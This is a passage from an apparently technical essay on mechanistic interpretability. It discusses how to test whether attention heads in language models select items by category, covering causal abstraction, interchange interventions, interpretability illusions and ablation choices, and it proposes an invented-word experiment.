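Now suppose the researchers shuffle the ontology, so that birds might fall under tools and hammers under drinks, and the head still passes 120 of 200 checks. Perhaps it selects nothing for the narrow request in 80 checks, and selects the last item on the list, whatever the request, in another 40. It would pass those 120 checks with any ontology. The real ontology could make a difference only in the remaining 80, and the head passed 50 of them. The corrected score is

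$$\frac{0.85 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.625$$

A score of zero means the head does no better with the real ontology than with a shuffled one, and a score of one means it passes every check.

The raw score can also rank heads in the wrong order. A second head might pass 140 checks with the real ontology and 20 with the shuffled one. Its raw score of 0.70 is lower than the first head's 0.85, but its corrected score of about 0.67 is higher than the first head's.

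With 200 independent checks of each kind, the standard error of the first head's corrected score is about 0.07, so the difference between these two heads could easily be due to chance. Checks that share words aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The shuffled ontology should also have the same number of levels and the same category sizes as the real one, since a very broad category makes the check easier to pass.

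### Hierarchies in internal vectors

No published study seems to have run these checks on attention heads. Most of the evidence about hierarchies concerns a model's vectors rather than how attention uses them.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, examined the last step of a model, where each word in the vocabulary has an output vector. The model scores a possible next word by the dot product of that vector with the final residual-stream vector. Park and colleagues wanted a vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ that would make animal words more likely without changing the odds between a mammal and a bird. They proved that if such vectors exist, every animal word has the same dot product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". They also proved that

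$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

The vector for "bird" is then the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part specific to birds.

Park and colleagues didn't expect training to produce such exact vectors, so they looked for approximate ones in Gemma-2B, a small Google model. They took 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and estimated a vector for each from 70% of its words. The remaining words' dot products with these vectors were roughly as predicted. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, multiplying the odds by nearly 170. The average log odds of reptile words over mammal words hardly changed (−0.06), but the standard deviation was 1.2, so the odds for individual pairs of words often changed by a factor of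 three.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the perpendicular vectors are uninformative. It reports a similar pattern for joy and sadness, for nonsense categories and for output vectors with random values. This is partly because Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 components, and random vectors with that many components are usually nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of typically about 0.02. Park and colleagues also rescale the output vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, which tends to make different words' vectors perpendicular.

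Nested sets of words produce the predicted geometry whatever the words mean, provided their vectors are perpendicular and equal in length. For example, suppose "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond" have perpendicular vectors of length one. If $p$ is the average of all six vectors and $c$ is the average of the first three, then $p \cdot c = p \cdot p = 1/6$, so $p \cdot (c - p) = 0$. This is the geometry predicted for a category and its subcategory, although neither set of words is a meaningful category.

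Kiho Park replied that the critics had plotted individual words for joy without estimating a vector for joy itself. Using their word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between the two emotions' vectors. He agreed that the first version of the paper had lacked sufficient baselines. The revised version includes a baseline with shuffled output vectors, which also gave perpendicular results as long as the child's words were a subset of the parent's.

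To break that dependence, Park and colleagues drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category. The real vectors stayed roughly perpendicular, but the shuffled ones didn't. If all the words had perpendicular vectors and the child had half as many words as its parent, this sampling would give an average cosine of about −0.24. The real vectors don't show this effect because words in one category share a component, so one sample resembles another. The revised experiment is therefore good evidence that the categories are more than arbitrary sets. But words that cluster by similarity would also share a component, so the experiment can't distinguish such clustering from a learned rule about inclusion.

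#### Parents and children in the middle layers

Park and colleagues' rescaling applies only to the final layer, and they could study only single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* removes both limits. For each kind of hierarchy and each level, it fits a linear map between a child's vector and its parent's, then tests the map on branches left out of the fitting. For places, for example, it fits the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tests them on Asia and Africa.

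Accuracy is the proportion of children that the map assigns to the right parent. Causality measures whether an edit can change the model's answer. In the prompt "Paris is part of", the edit subtracts the vector for "part of France" at "Paris" and adds the one for "part of Germany". It succeeds if Germany then becomes more likely than France. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Hierarchy | Accuracy | Causality |
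|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A simpler method represented each parent by the average of its children. For organisms, it reached an accuracy of only 0.44 and a causality of 0.18, so closeness to an average member doesn't explain the whole result.

These scores count each level separately, so an answer can count as correct even when it contradicts the answer at another level. In one example, the maps correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans, then placed it among the fish at the next level. In another, they wrongly placed the Chinese city of Leping in India, then correctly placed it in Eastern Asia, which doesn't include India. A subsumption check would record a failure in both cases.

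The location hierarchy also tests a part-whole relation rather than a category relation. Tokyo is part of Japan, and a city doesn't inherit a country's properties the way a robin inherits the properties of birds.

If a model had one general operation for moving from a category to its parent, a map fitted to organisms should also work for organisations. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy stayed fairly high when the map came from another domain, but causality fell sharply, and for some pairs of domains the edits almost never worked. In Qwen3 14B, the two measures differed widely even within a domain. On the examples that all four models in the study could answer, its accuracy for organisms was 0.80 and its causality was 0.12.

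#### Taxonomy or similarity

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025) tested inheritance more directly in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. They assigned a novel property to a category and tested whether models extended it to something else, as a person told a new fact about birds might apply it to sparrows. A model that relied only on taxonomy should extend the property equally to every kind of bird, while one that relied only on similarity should extend it as readily to a non-bird as to a bird if both resembled birds to the same degree.

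The models used both taxonomy and similarity, and were most likely to extend the property when the two categories were taxonomically related and highly similar. Rodriguez and colleagues also intervened on the models' internal representations, but they didn't examine whether particular attention heads select by category. Their result is close to what we'd expect from a soft version of inheritance, in which a penguin inherits the properties of birds less strongly than a sparrow does. The law stated above allows this only if the penguin is a stated exception.

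### Hierarchies in attention

A model can learn a taxonomy without using it to decide what to attend to. In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland (2025) trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on 92 sentences, such as "robin can fly", about eight living things from a hierarchy by the psychologist Ross Quillian. The similarities the model learned among the eight had an average correlation of 0.73 with those in ten pretrained language models.

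The query and key matrices barely changed during training. The head divided its attention about equally between the item and the relation, as it had at the start, and a simplified model with both weights fixed at 0.5 learned in the same way. The model's knowledge of living things was in its embeddings, its value and output matrices, and its final layer. This isn't surprising, since each sentence contained only one item and the head didn't have to select among several. The training data also stated facts such as "robin can move" separately for each item, so the model could learn them without inferring them from the category. Still, the result shows that a model's vectors can contain a hierarchy when its attention doesn't.

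*Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence from a large pretrained model. In one of its 384 tasks, John might have an apple and Mary a dog, and the model has to complete "So Mary has a kind of" with "animal". The model must find Mary's item and then its category. Other tasks use relations such as the country of a city or the use of a tool, and half of them require a yes or no answer. GPT-4 averaged 71.5% across all the tasks.

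Ni and colleagues traced how Vicuna-33B, a Llama model fine-tuned on conversations, solves eight tasks. They used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of activation patching from gradients and needs much less computation. The important components included relating heads, which attend between tokens that stand in a given relation. Some attend from "fruit" to "apple", others from a name to its earlier occurrence. In the yes-or-no tasks, their outputs help later heads respond to true or false statements. When the researchers activated the later heads for the wrong answer and disabled those for the right one, accuracy fell from 100% to 60% on 330 examples that Vicuna had originally answered correctly.

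This intervention is better evidence for the role of the later heads than for the role of the relating heads. Ni and colleagues didn't intervene on the relating heads in tasks where the model completes a positive statement. In the yes-or-no tasks, they intervened on the relating heads together with another class of heads, so we can't tell how much the relating heads contributed alone.

The attention from "fruit" to "apple" might also have little to do with categories. The two words often occur together, and at least one relating head, head 39 of layer 7, belongs to the circuits for more than one of the tasks, which involve kinds, uses and countries. If the same head links "fruit" with "apple" and "writing" with "pen", it may respond to relatedness in general.

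The design doesn't test an ontology either, because its categories have only one level. Dogs are classed as animals, for example, but no task includes a narrower category, such as bird, within animal. Ni and colleagues examined 100 of Vicuna's errors and found that in 88 the model had applied the relation to the wrong item, such as answering "fruit" because of someone else's lemon. The model usually categorized the item correctly but chose one that belonged to the wrong person.

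Other evidence about attention has similar gaps. The hyponym heads in the AGENDA study were named for what they output. The category directions in Llama's query-key space separate one category at a time, with no test of whether one category includes another.

### Words that make the laws hard to test

A robin is a typical bird but not a typical animal. Suppose that when the prompt calls for an animal, a head gives a dog a logit of 4, a robin 2 and the start-of-text token 1. The head selects the robin, as subsumption requires, because the robin's logit exceeds the start-of-text token's. But the robin receives only 11% of the attention because the dog takes most of it. Researchers who required at least 20% would record a violation that disappears when they remove the dog. If the robin's logit were 0.5, the head would violate subsumption because that is below the start-of-text token's logit.

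Penguins are of limited use for testing inheritance, because a head that selects by resemblance to typical flying birds would correctly leave out the penguin when the prompt asks for something that can fly. A kakapo is a harder test, because it resembles other parrots but can't fly. Asking for something with feathers also helps, since a penguin has them and a bat doesn't.

Whether a tomato counts as a fruit, a vegetable or both depends on the ontology. An attention head that selects it as both violates disjointness only if the ontology states that no fruit is a vegetable. A greengrocer might accept that statement, but botanists have no reason to, because "vegetable" isn't a botanical category. The head may also select the tomato as a fruit in a text about seeds and as a vegetable in a recipe. Researchers could test both contexts and score each against its own ontology, provided they choose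 the ontologies in advance.

"Crane" names a bird and a machine. When the list comes first, the key at "crane" is the same whether the request is for animals or machines, so a head could reasonably select it for either. Selecting it for both would reflect the word's two meanings rather than a violation of the rule that animals and machines are disjoint. A sentence about a building site before the list would settle the meaning. Without such context, ambiguous words should be counted separately.

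If a model splits "jellyfish" into the tokens "jelly" and "fish", a head might select the second token when the prompt asks for a fish. The head could be misclassifying jellyfish as fish or just matching the word "fish". Adding up the attention to all of an item's tokens also favors long names, because three tokens with equal logits receive three times as much attention as one, whatever they name. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* uses the vector at the last token of each child. This is a reasonable rule for attention too, because only that token's vector can reflect the whole name.

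The most serious difficulty is that similar things usually belong to the same category. Park and colleagues found that categories close together in WordNet had similar vectors, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes this kind of geometry to which words occur together in text. A head's attention could match most of an ontology just by responding to those statistics.

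The corrected score doesn't solve this problem. Suppose similarity and taxonomy conflict in 20 of the 200 subsumption checks. In one, the head selects an orca as a whale and must then also select it as a mammal, although an orca looks more like a fish. A head that selects purely by similarity could fail all 20, fail 10 others for unrelated reasons and pass the remaining 170. Shuffling the ontology would destroy its match with similarity as well as with taxonomy, so the head could again pass only 120 checks on the shuffled ontology, giving it a corrected score of 0.625. Its score of zero on the 20 conflicting checks would be much more informative.

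### Several ontologies for the same head

A head that passed every check could still fit more than one ontology. Suppose it selects a robin and an eagle for a narrower category, and a robin, an eagle, a trout and a dog for the broader category of animals. The narrower category could be birds or flying animals, because nobody has tested a bat or a penguin. If ten words remain untested, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways to complete each category, and the data can't distinguish between them.

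The relations between categories are just as uncertain. One ontology might list 50 words under "bird" and state that every bird is an animal, while another might list the same 50 words under both "bird" and "animal" without stating how the categories are related. Both predict the same attention for all 50 words.

Testing the word "bat" can show whether the head selects birds or flying animals. An invented word can distinguish the general statement from the two lists, because it appears on neither list. If a text states that a dax is a kind of bird and a later sentence requires an animal, only the general statement predicts that the head will select the dax. Researchers would also need a control text in which a dax is a kind of birdcage. If the head still selects the dax, it's probably responding to the association between "bird" and "animal".

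A shorter ontology is preferable if it predicts selections on new words equally well. The general statement replaces 50 entries, so it is clearly preferable by this standard. But brevity only gives researchers a reason to prefer a description, and the head may still have learned the two lists.

An intervention could test whether a head's test for birds builds on its test for animals. If the geometry Park and colleagues describe also holds in the head's keys, the key for "eagle" contains a part shared by all animals and a part specific to birds. Researchers could remove the shared part and leave the rest unchanged. If the bird test builds on the animal test, the eagle's logit should fall for both animal and bird queries. If the two tests are independent, the head should stop selecting the eagle as an animal but still select it as a bird.

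## When a head can be said to implement a typed rule

A head might have one general test for birds, or its weights might hold a separate entry for each bird. If both versions attend to the same words, each behaves as if it follows a rule about birds, but only the version with the general test clearly uses that rule to compute its attention.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recall the philosopher Ned Block's extreme case from 1981, a "Blockhead" that imitates intelligence by looking up every answer in an enormous memorised table. To find the requested item in lists of five, drawn in any order from 200 nouns, with 20 possible requests, a Blockhead would need a table of about six trillion entries. A program could do the same task with 200 category labels and one comparison.

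Llama-70B's 70 billion parameters are too few to store the larger table, but they could store something in between, such as a score for every pair of request and noun, which takes only 4,000 entries. The program, Blockhead and this table of scores would all give the same answers, so we have to change something inside them to tell them apart. The program holds the requested category in one place, and changing it there changes the answer for any list, while Blockhead has no place where such a change could be made.

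### A program, a map and a test

Causal abstraction turns this idea into a definition. It requires a short program, a map from the program's variables to parts of the network, and agreement between the two when researchers change a variable in the program and the matching part of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose it as an account of what it means for any system, including a brain, to implement a computation. The condition is

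$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the program, $i$ is an intervention on the network, $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding intervention on the program, and $\tau$ translates the network's internal state into values of the program's variables.

For the fruit-finding task, the program can have two variables. $W$ is the wanted category, and $C$ lists the categories of the items in order. The program returns the item whose entry in $C$ equals $W$.

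For example, a base prompt could contain the list "Peach, Scooter, Phone" and a request for the vehicle, and a source prompt could contain the list "Bus, Apple, Hammer" and a request for the fruit. We can copy $W$, $C$ or both from the source to the base, and the program predicts the answer in each case.

| Copied from the source | $W$ | $C$ | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | vehicle | fruit, vehicle, device | Scooter |
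| $W$ | fruit | fruit, vehicle, device | Peach |
| $C$ | vehicle | vehicle, fruit, tool | Peach |
| Both | fruit | vehicle, fruit, tool | Scooter |

Copying a value in this way is an interchange intervention, another name for activation patching. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of interventions after which the network gives the answer the program predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\, \mathcal{L}(b_n, i_n) = \mathcal{H}(b_n, \omega(i_n)) \,\right]$$

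Here $b_n$ is the base prompt of test $n$, $i_n$ is the intervention, and the bracket equals 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Suppose researchers try all three interventions on 100 pairs of prompts like these, and the network's answer matches the program's in 90 cases for $W$, 80 for $C$ and 55 for both together. The IIA is then 225/300, or 0.75.

That number should be compared with a baseline of 0.33, the score on these pairs of a patch that had no effect. Such a patch would leave the answer at "Scooter", which happens to be right when both variables change. An average can also hide where the program fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore sorts inputs into groups whose internal values can stand in for one another, and trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. Full implementation would require an IIA of 1, but in practice researchers treat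 implementation as a matter of degree. For example, Asiaee (2026) calls IIA a graded measure of faithfulness in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*.

The filter-head experiments fit this scheme well. The map assigns $W$ to the queries of 79 heads and $C$ to the keys at the items. The causality score of 0.863 is close to an IIA for $W$. Sen Sharma and colleagues swapped the keys after replacing the queries, so the score of 0.783 for that test is close to an IIA for both variables. When the question comes before the list, the same map fails almost completely, although the program still describes which item the model should choose.

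### The triviality problem

Networks rarely store a variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An earlier study could not find the program's variables in any set of neurons, but found them after rotating the space of internal vectors. Researchers usually look for such rotations with distributed alignment search, which trains the rotation by gradient descent until the network's answers under intervention agree with the program's.

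If rotations are allowed, more complicated maps might be too. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under five premises, that almost any network implements almost any program if the map only has to be invertible.

1. *The possible inputs are countable.* This holds for text, because every prompt is a finite string of tokens.
2. *Different inputs give different vectors at every layer.* No information about the input disappears on the way. The paper shows that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.
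3. *Every answer is reachable from every layer.* For each possible answer, some vector at that layer would make the network give it.
4. *The program fits.* The network has enough layers and neurons to assign each of the program's variables a place in the right order.
5. *The network solves the task.* Without interventions, it gives the same answers as the program.

These premises imply that some invertible map makes the program agree with the network under every interchange intervention. By the second premise, the vector at a given layer identifies the whole prompt, so a flexible enough map can compute what $W$ and $C$ should be. By the third, some vector always produces the answer the program predicts, and the map can send the altered state to that vector. The map could therefore contain the information that a peach is a fruit, even if the network had never used it.

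The theorem's premises are hard to reject. The third may fail in some networks, since the last layer can make certain outputs unreachable, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models can produce nearly all of their outputs. The theorem also covers only values that real inputs produce, but researchers normally test a program within that limit.

The experiments went further than the theorem. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations worked much worse in the third layer of a small trained network than in earlier layers. That difference might have indicated where the network stores its comparisons, but it disappeared with a flexible non-linear map. IIA exceeded 80% even in an untrained network, compared with about 50% for guessing.

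The researchers then used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their program has one variable, which records the order of the names. In untrained Pythia models, a non-linear map reached an IIA of 100%. These models can't do the task at all, so they violate the fifth premise, and the map must have supplied the missing ability. The random-weights objection to the category-theory descriptions therefore applies to this result too.

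#### Which maps to allow

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million parameters, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the IIA of an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. But the restriction assumes that networks encode variables linearly, and researchers have found exceptions, including small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in the length of a vector. The IIA of linear maps also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task.

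A better reason to prefer linear maps for an attention head is that its logits are dot products, so for a given query, the head can use only a linear function of the key. If researchers needed an eight-layer map to find "fruit" in a key, the head couldn't be using it in that form. This fits a suggestion by Geiger and colleagues that a map should use the representations the system itself works with.

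A second reply is to require that the map generalise. The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited sample. Sutter and colleagues' map worked on new sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low on names it hadn't seen in training. A map for the fruit-finding program should likewise work on fruits, and preferably whole categories, that weren't used to choose it. The map for filter heads does fairly well on this test, because the heads chosen for object categories also work for professions.

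Simplicity is harder to use as a criterion. The debate over control tasks for probes involved the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and Sutter and colleagues point out that it never settled how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. The program has to be simple as well. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as faithful if its output stays within a chosen distance of the circuit's, and notes that every circuit is then a perfect interpretation of itself, which isn't very useful. The filter-head map, at least, can contain little knowledge about fruit, since it only specifies which heads to include.

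Geiger and colleagues also give a more radical reply, in which they accept the theorem. They hold that a network implements a program in a minimal sense if some map lets us control the network exactly as the program predicts, but they deny that every such implementation explains anything. A contrived map won't help us predict what a child or a model will do with new objects. I think this only moves the problem from implementation to explanation. We could say that Llama implements the fruit program under some map and still not know whether it would accept an olive as a fruit.

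### Interventions that create an effect

Even a linear intervention can produce the right answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that replace only one direction of a vector. If $a$ is the vector from the source run, $b$ the vector from the base run and $v$ a direction of length one, the patched vector is

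$$b' = b + (v \cdot a - v \cdot b)\, v$$

The illusion arises when $v$ is the sum of two unrelated directions, scaled to length one. The *disconnected* direction has different values in the two prompts but does not affect anything later in the network. The *dormant* direction could change the answer but has the same value in both prompts.

For example, let the first component of a vector be 1 when the prompt asks for a fruit and −1 when it asks for a vehicle, and suppose later layers ignore it. Let the second component be 0 in both cases, and suppose the model would answer "Peach" if it were 1. Then $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (-1, 0)$. Patching the first component alone changes nothing that later layers can read, and patching the second changes nothing at all. But if $v$ is $(0.71, 0.71)$, the patch adds $(1, 1)$ to $b$ and gives

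$$b' = (0, 1)$$

The model now answers "Peach" because the patch activated an idle pathway, based on a difference that the model doesn't use. The answer therefore doesn't show that $v$ represents the requested category. Makelov and colleagues found this effect in real models, including for a direction in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had judged to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also found a genuine direction for the same information in the residual stream, so their criticism doesn't apply to every patch of this kind.

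Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that a direction can be genuine even if later layers ignore part of it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) summarise the objection in *Parasite Features* by saying that the directions along which a model encodes something needn't be perpendicular to those that later layers discard. In the example, the two prompts might naturally give $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. The model would then encode the request along $v$, although only the second component matters later. We can distinguish this case from the illusion by removing the part that later layers ignore and patching again, because the effect would survive here but disappear in the illusion.

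*Parasite Features* describes a wider version of the problem, in which both directions may be active in normal use but are unrelated. In English, a subject's gender doesn't affect whether the verb is singular or plural. Yet a nearly rotational linear map trained on Pythia-1B made the model appear to follow a rule that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". The map connected a direction that separates the genders to one that controls the verb's number. It also worked on held-out sentences, so generalisation alone doesn't exclude this kind of error.

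In a more worrying case, researchers had taken seriously the hypothesis that Llama 3.1-8B computes a variable for carrying the one when it adds numbers such as 27 and 64. The same kind of map identified a two-dimensional part of the residual stream that seemed to hold this variable, and patching it changed the tens digit as predicted. But removing those two dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore seems to add without them, though it may still compute the carry elsewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form.

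The transfers between filter heads are less prone to these illusions because they replace whole queries and don't use a direction trained to produce the effect. Andrew Lee and colleagues used directions to exchange keys in Llama, but they computed them from average differences between real keys. A component that is the same for two categories contributes nothing to the average difference between them, so these directions are unlikely to contain a dormant part.

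### What to put in place of a disabled part

Ablation has a free choice of its own. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, make it explicit by writing the activations of a partly disabled model as

$$z = m \odot z_x + (1 - m) \odot \tilde{z}$$

where $z_x$ contains the normal values for input $x$, the mask $m$ is 1 for parts that stay and 0 for parts that go, $\odot$ multiplies component by component, and $\tilde{z}$ is the replacement. Zero ablation sets $\tilde{z}$ to zero, mean ablation uses an average over a dataset, and resample ablation uses the value from another input.

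The choice can reverse the result. Suppose a head's query is $(4, 0)$ when the prompt asks for a fruit and $(0, 4)$ when it asks for a vehicle. The keys are $(1, 0)$ for "apple", $(0, 1)$ for "truck" and $(0.25, 0.25)$ for the start-of-text token. If we leave out the scaling factor and disable the query in a prompt that asks for a fruit, the attention weights are:

| Replacement for the query | apple | truck | start token |
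|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Zero | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mean over fruit and vehicle prompts | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Mean over fruit prompts only | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Query from a vehicle prompt | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

Replacing the head's query with its mean over fruit prompts has no effect, because the mean still selects for fruit, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the query doesn't matter. Replacing it with the query from a vehicle prompt makes the head select the wrong item, so any fall in accuracy would combine the effects of removing the right query and adding a wrong one. Setting the query to zero removes the selection for fruit, but a zero query may be unlike any query the model produces in normal use.

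Mondorf and colleagues ran both zero and mean ablation on a transformer that edits strings. With mean ablation, the circuit they found for copying a string was right 99% of the time, but it never succeeded at a task that also repeats the last symbol, which the full model does almost perfectly. The researchers set the ablated parts to their averages from the copying task in both tests, so some of that failure may come from the replacement values and the rest from missing parts.

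#### Heads that compensate

The effect of disabling a head can also understate the head's contribution. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that ordinarily inactive components can take over when an earlier component stops working. Suppose one head adds 3 to the output score of "Peach", and a backup head adds 2.5 only if the first is disabled. Disabling the first head lowers the score by 0.5, and disabling the backup has no effect. Disabling both lowers it by 3, six times the sum of the separate effects.

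For this reason, *Parasite Features* treats the fall of only 0.3 points in the addition experiment as strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the two dimensions. The same doubt applies to counting matching items, which Llama-70B could still do fairly well without its filter heads. Another mechanism might always do the counting, or it might take over only after the ablation. To find out which, researchers would have to record the other heads' outputs before and after the ablation and see which change.

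### Whether a rule needs its own place in the network

Suppose a map passes every test and the interventions are sound. Then the head's query holds the required category, the keys hold the items' categories, and the head attends where the two match. The rule that the categories must match is implicit in the matrix $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, which is the same for every prompt, and nothing in this account represents the rule explicitly.

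One argument against requiring an internal statement of the rule is that it leads to a regress. If a system needed such a statement to follow a rule, it would need another rule for applying the statement, then a statement of that rule, and so on. At some point, the system must follow a rule because of how it is built, without consulting a statement of it. For example, a computer's adding circuit contains no description of addition, but it would be odd to deny that it adds.

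Geiger and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which even a variable has no ordinary location. An obvious circuit for comparing two pairs of objects has one unit for whether the first two match, another for whether the second two match, and a third that compares these results. In a second circuit, the first unit still detects whether the first two objects match, but the second unit computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. Changing the first unit now has no effect on the answer, even though it holds the correct value of the program's first variable. To change that variable, a researcher has to rewrite the function that the second unit computes. The second circuit still implements the program under an invertible change of variables. Geiger and colleagues accept this as implementation in their minimal sense, but they concede that we might not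 want to explain the circuit's success by saying that it represents whether the first two objects match.

The case for a separate vehicle (a part of the network that carries the content) starts from three conditions that Geiger and colleagues list as normally required for representation: the vehicle must carry information about something, the system must use that information, and the vehicle must be able to misrepresent it. The first unit in the second circuit fails the second condition. The third is hard to apply to implicit rules. If a head selects "jellyfish" when the query is for a fish, we can say that it follows the rule for fish and has made a mistake. We can also say that it has correctly followed a different rule, which admits anything with "fish" in its name. The second description fits the head's behaviour better, so calling the selection a mistake means preferring a simpler but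 less accurate program.

Encoding a rule in its own part of the network would also have practical consequences. If one part encodes that every bird is an animal, changing that part should affect the network's outputs about all birds. If the network stores the relation separately for each kind of bird, retraining it on robins might not affect its outputs about eagles.

I'd require an identifiable representation of each of the two categories, but not of the rule that compares them. The wanted category and the items change from prompt to prompt, so something in the network has to carry them, and researchers can look for it and replace it. The comparison never changes, so it could reasonably be built into fixed weights. But a table of 4,000 scores for requests and nouns also consists of fixed weights. It would count as the same rule only if the scores came from something the nouns share, so that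 a new fruit received the right score without its own entry.

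## A test that separates typed selection from its rivals

To get a fruit without an entry of its own, researchers can invent a word, tell the model in the prompt that it names a fruit, and see whether a head selects it. The test proposed below is built around such invented words. Published experiments supply most of its parts, but nobody seems to have combined them and applied them to individual attention heads.

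Rodriguez and colleagues have already run the part of this test that sets taxonomy against similarity, by testing whether models extend a new property from a category to its members. Their nouns came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. Each category had as many non-members as members, and half of the non-members were fairly similar to it. For example, on a similarity measure derived from human judgments, a bee is more similar to a bird (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

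They then trained a rotation of the models' internal vectors to isolate the judgment that one thing is a kind of another. In all four models, interchange intervention accuracy was 17 or 18 points lower on cases where similarity and taxonomy conflict than on a balanced test set. In Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 0.85 to 0.67. With a similarity measure derived from text, the drop was only 3 to 5 points. They conclude that similarity and taxonomy are entangled in these models, but a single head might still use one and ignore the other.

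*Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) proposes a similar contrast for pictures but does not test it. A learner that has seen a new word applied to a bus, a motorcycle and a tractor should extend it to a vehicle that looks different, but not to a look-alike that isn't a vehicle.

### Four hypotheses

Every attention logit is a dot product of a query and a key, so every head trivially measures their similarity. The hypotheses differ in which features they say enter that product. Suppose the prompt asks for a tool.

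- *Type.* The logit depends on whether the item is a tool, and all tools score about the same.
- *Similarity.* The logit rises with the item's resemblance to typical tools or to the word "tool", whether or not the item is one.
- *Stored pairs.* The weights hold a separate entry for each familiar pair, such as "tool" and "hammer", or they match a word only with itself.
- *Flag.* Earlier layers have already compared the item with the request and left a mark in its vector. The head looks for the mark.

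A real head may combine several of these, but it helps to work out first what each would do alone.

### Materials

The simplest prompt defines two invented words, as in "A dax is a tool. A wug is a drink." It then gives a list that contains both and asks for the tool. With only one invented word, a model could answer correctly just because that word had occurred near the right label. Half of the prompts swap the definitions so that any accidental resemblance, such as "dax" looking a little like "axe", cancels out. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) uses counterbalanced pairs for this reason.

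Such a prompt still has a shortcut. A head could find the word "tool" in the definition, and the model could then copy the noun beside it. A two-step hierarchy removes the shortcut:

- Every blick is a tool. Every fep is a drink.
- A dax is a blick. A wug is a fep.

The noun beside "tool" is now "blick", which isn't on the list. "Dax" and "tool" never appear in the same sentence, which weakens the association between them.

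The definitions have to come before the list, because the keys of the listed words can't contain information from later text. Moving the definitions after the list is a useful check. If a head still seems to pick out the dax in the list, it must be responding to something other than the stated kind.

If the test uses familiar words, it needs pairs in which the word outside the category is more similar to the category's name than the word inside it. For example, when the prompt asks for a fruit, "orchard" is more similar to "fruit" than "olive" is, but only an olive is a fruit. Rodriguez and colleagues used a text-based measure that gives "headlight" a similarity to "vehicle" of 0.82 and "hot-air balloon" only 0.59. Their results depended heavily on the measure, so a test should use at least two similarity measures.

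Every list should appear both with the question first and with it last. A head that uses only flags has no flags to attend to when the question comes last.

| Condition | Type | Similarity | Stored pairs | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olive and orchard, fruit requested, question last | Olive | Orchard | Olive, if it has an entry | No preference |
| Invented words, one step, question last | The dax | The word most associated with "tool" | No preference in the list, but may match "tool" in the definition | No preference |
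| Invented words, two steps, question last | The dax | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| Keys of "dax" and "wug" taken from a prompt with their definitions reversed, question last | Attention moves to the wug | No change | No change | No change |
| Query taken from a request for another category, question last | Moves to a member of that category | Moves to the item most similar to that category | Moves only to words with an entry | No change |
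| Any of these lists, question first | Same choice as before | Same choice as before | Same choice as before | Whichever item earlier layers have marked |
| Question first, flag planted on a wrong item | No change | No change | No change | Moves to the planted flag |

In the similarity column, resemblance means how similar the words were before the prompt. A definition might also change a word's vector until it resembles "tool". That version of the similarity hypothesis is harder to separate from the type hypothesis and needs its own test, described with the regression below.

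### Whether models can learn the words

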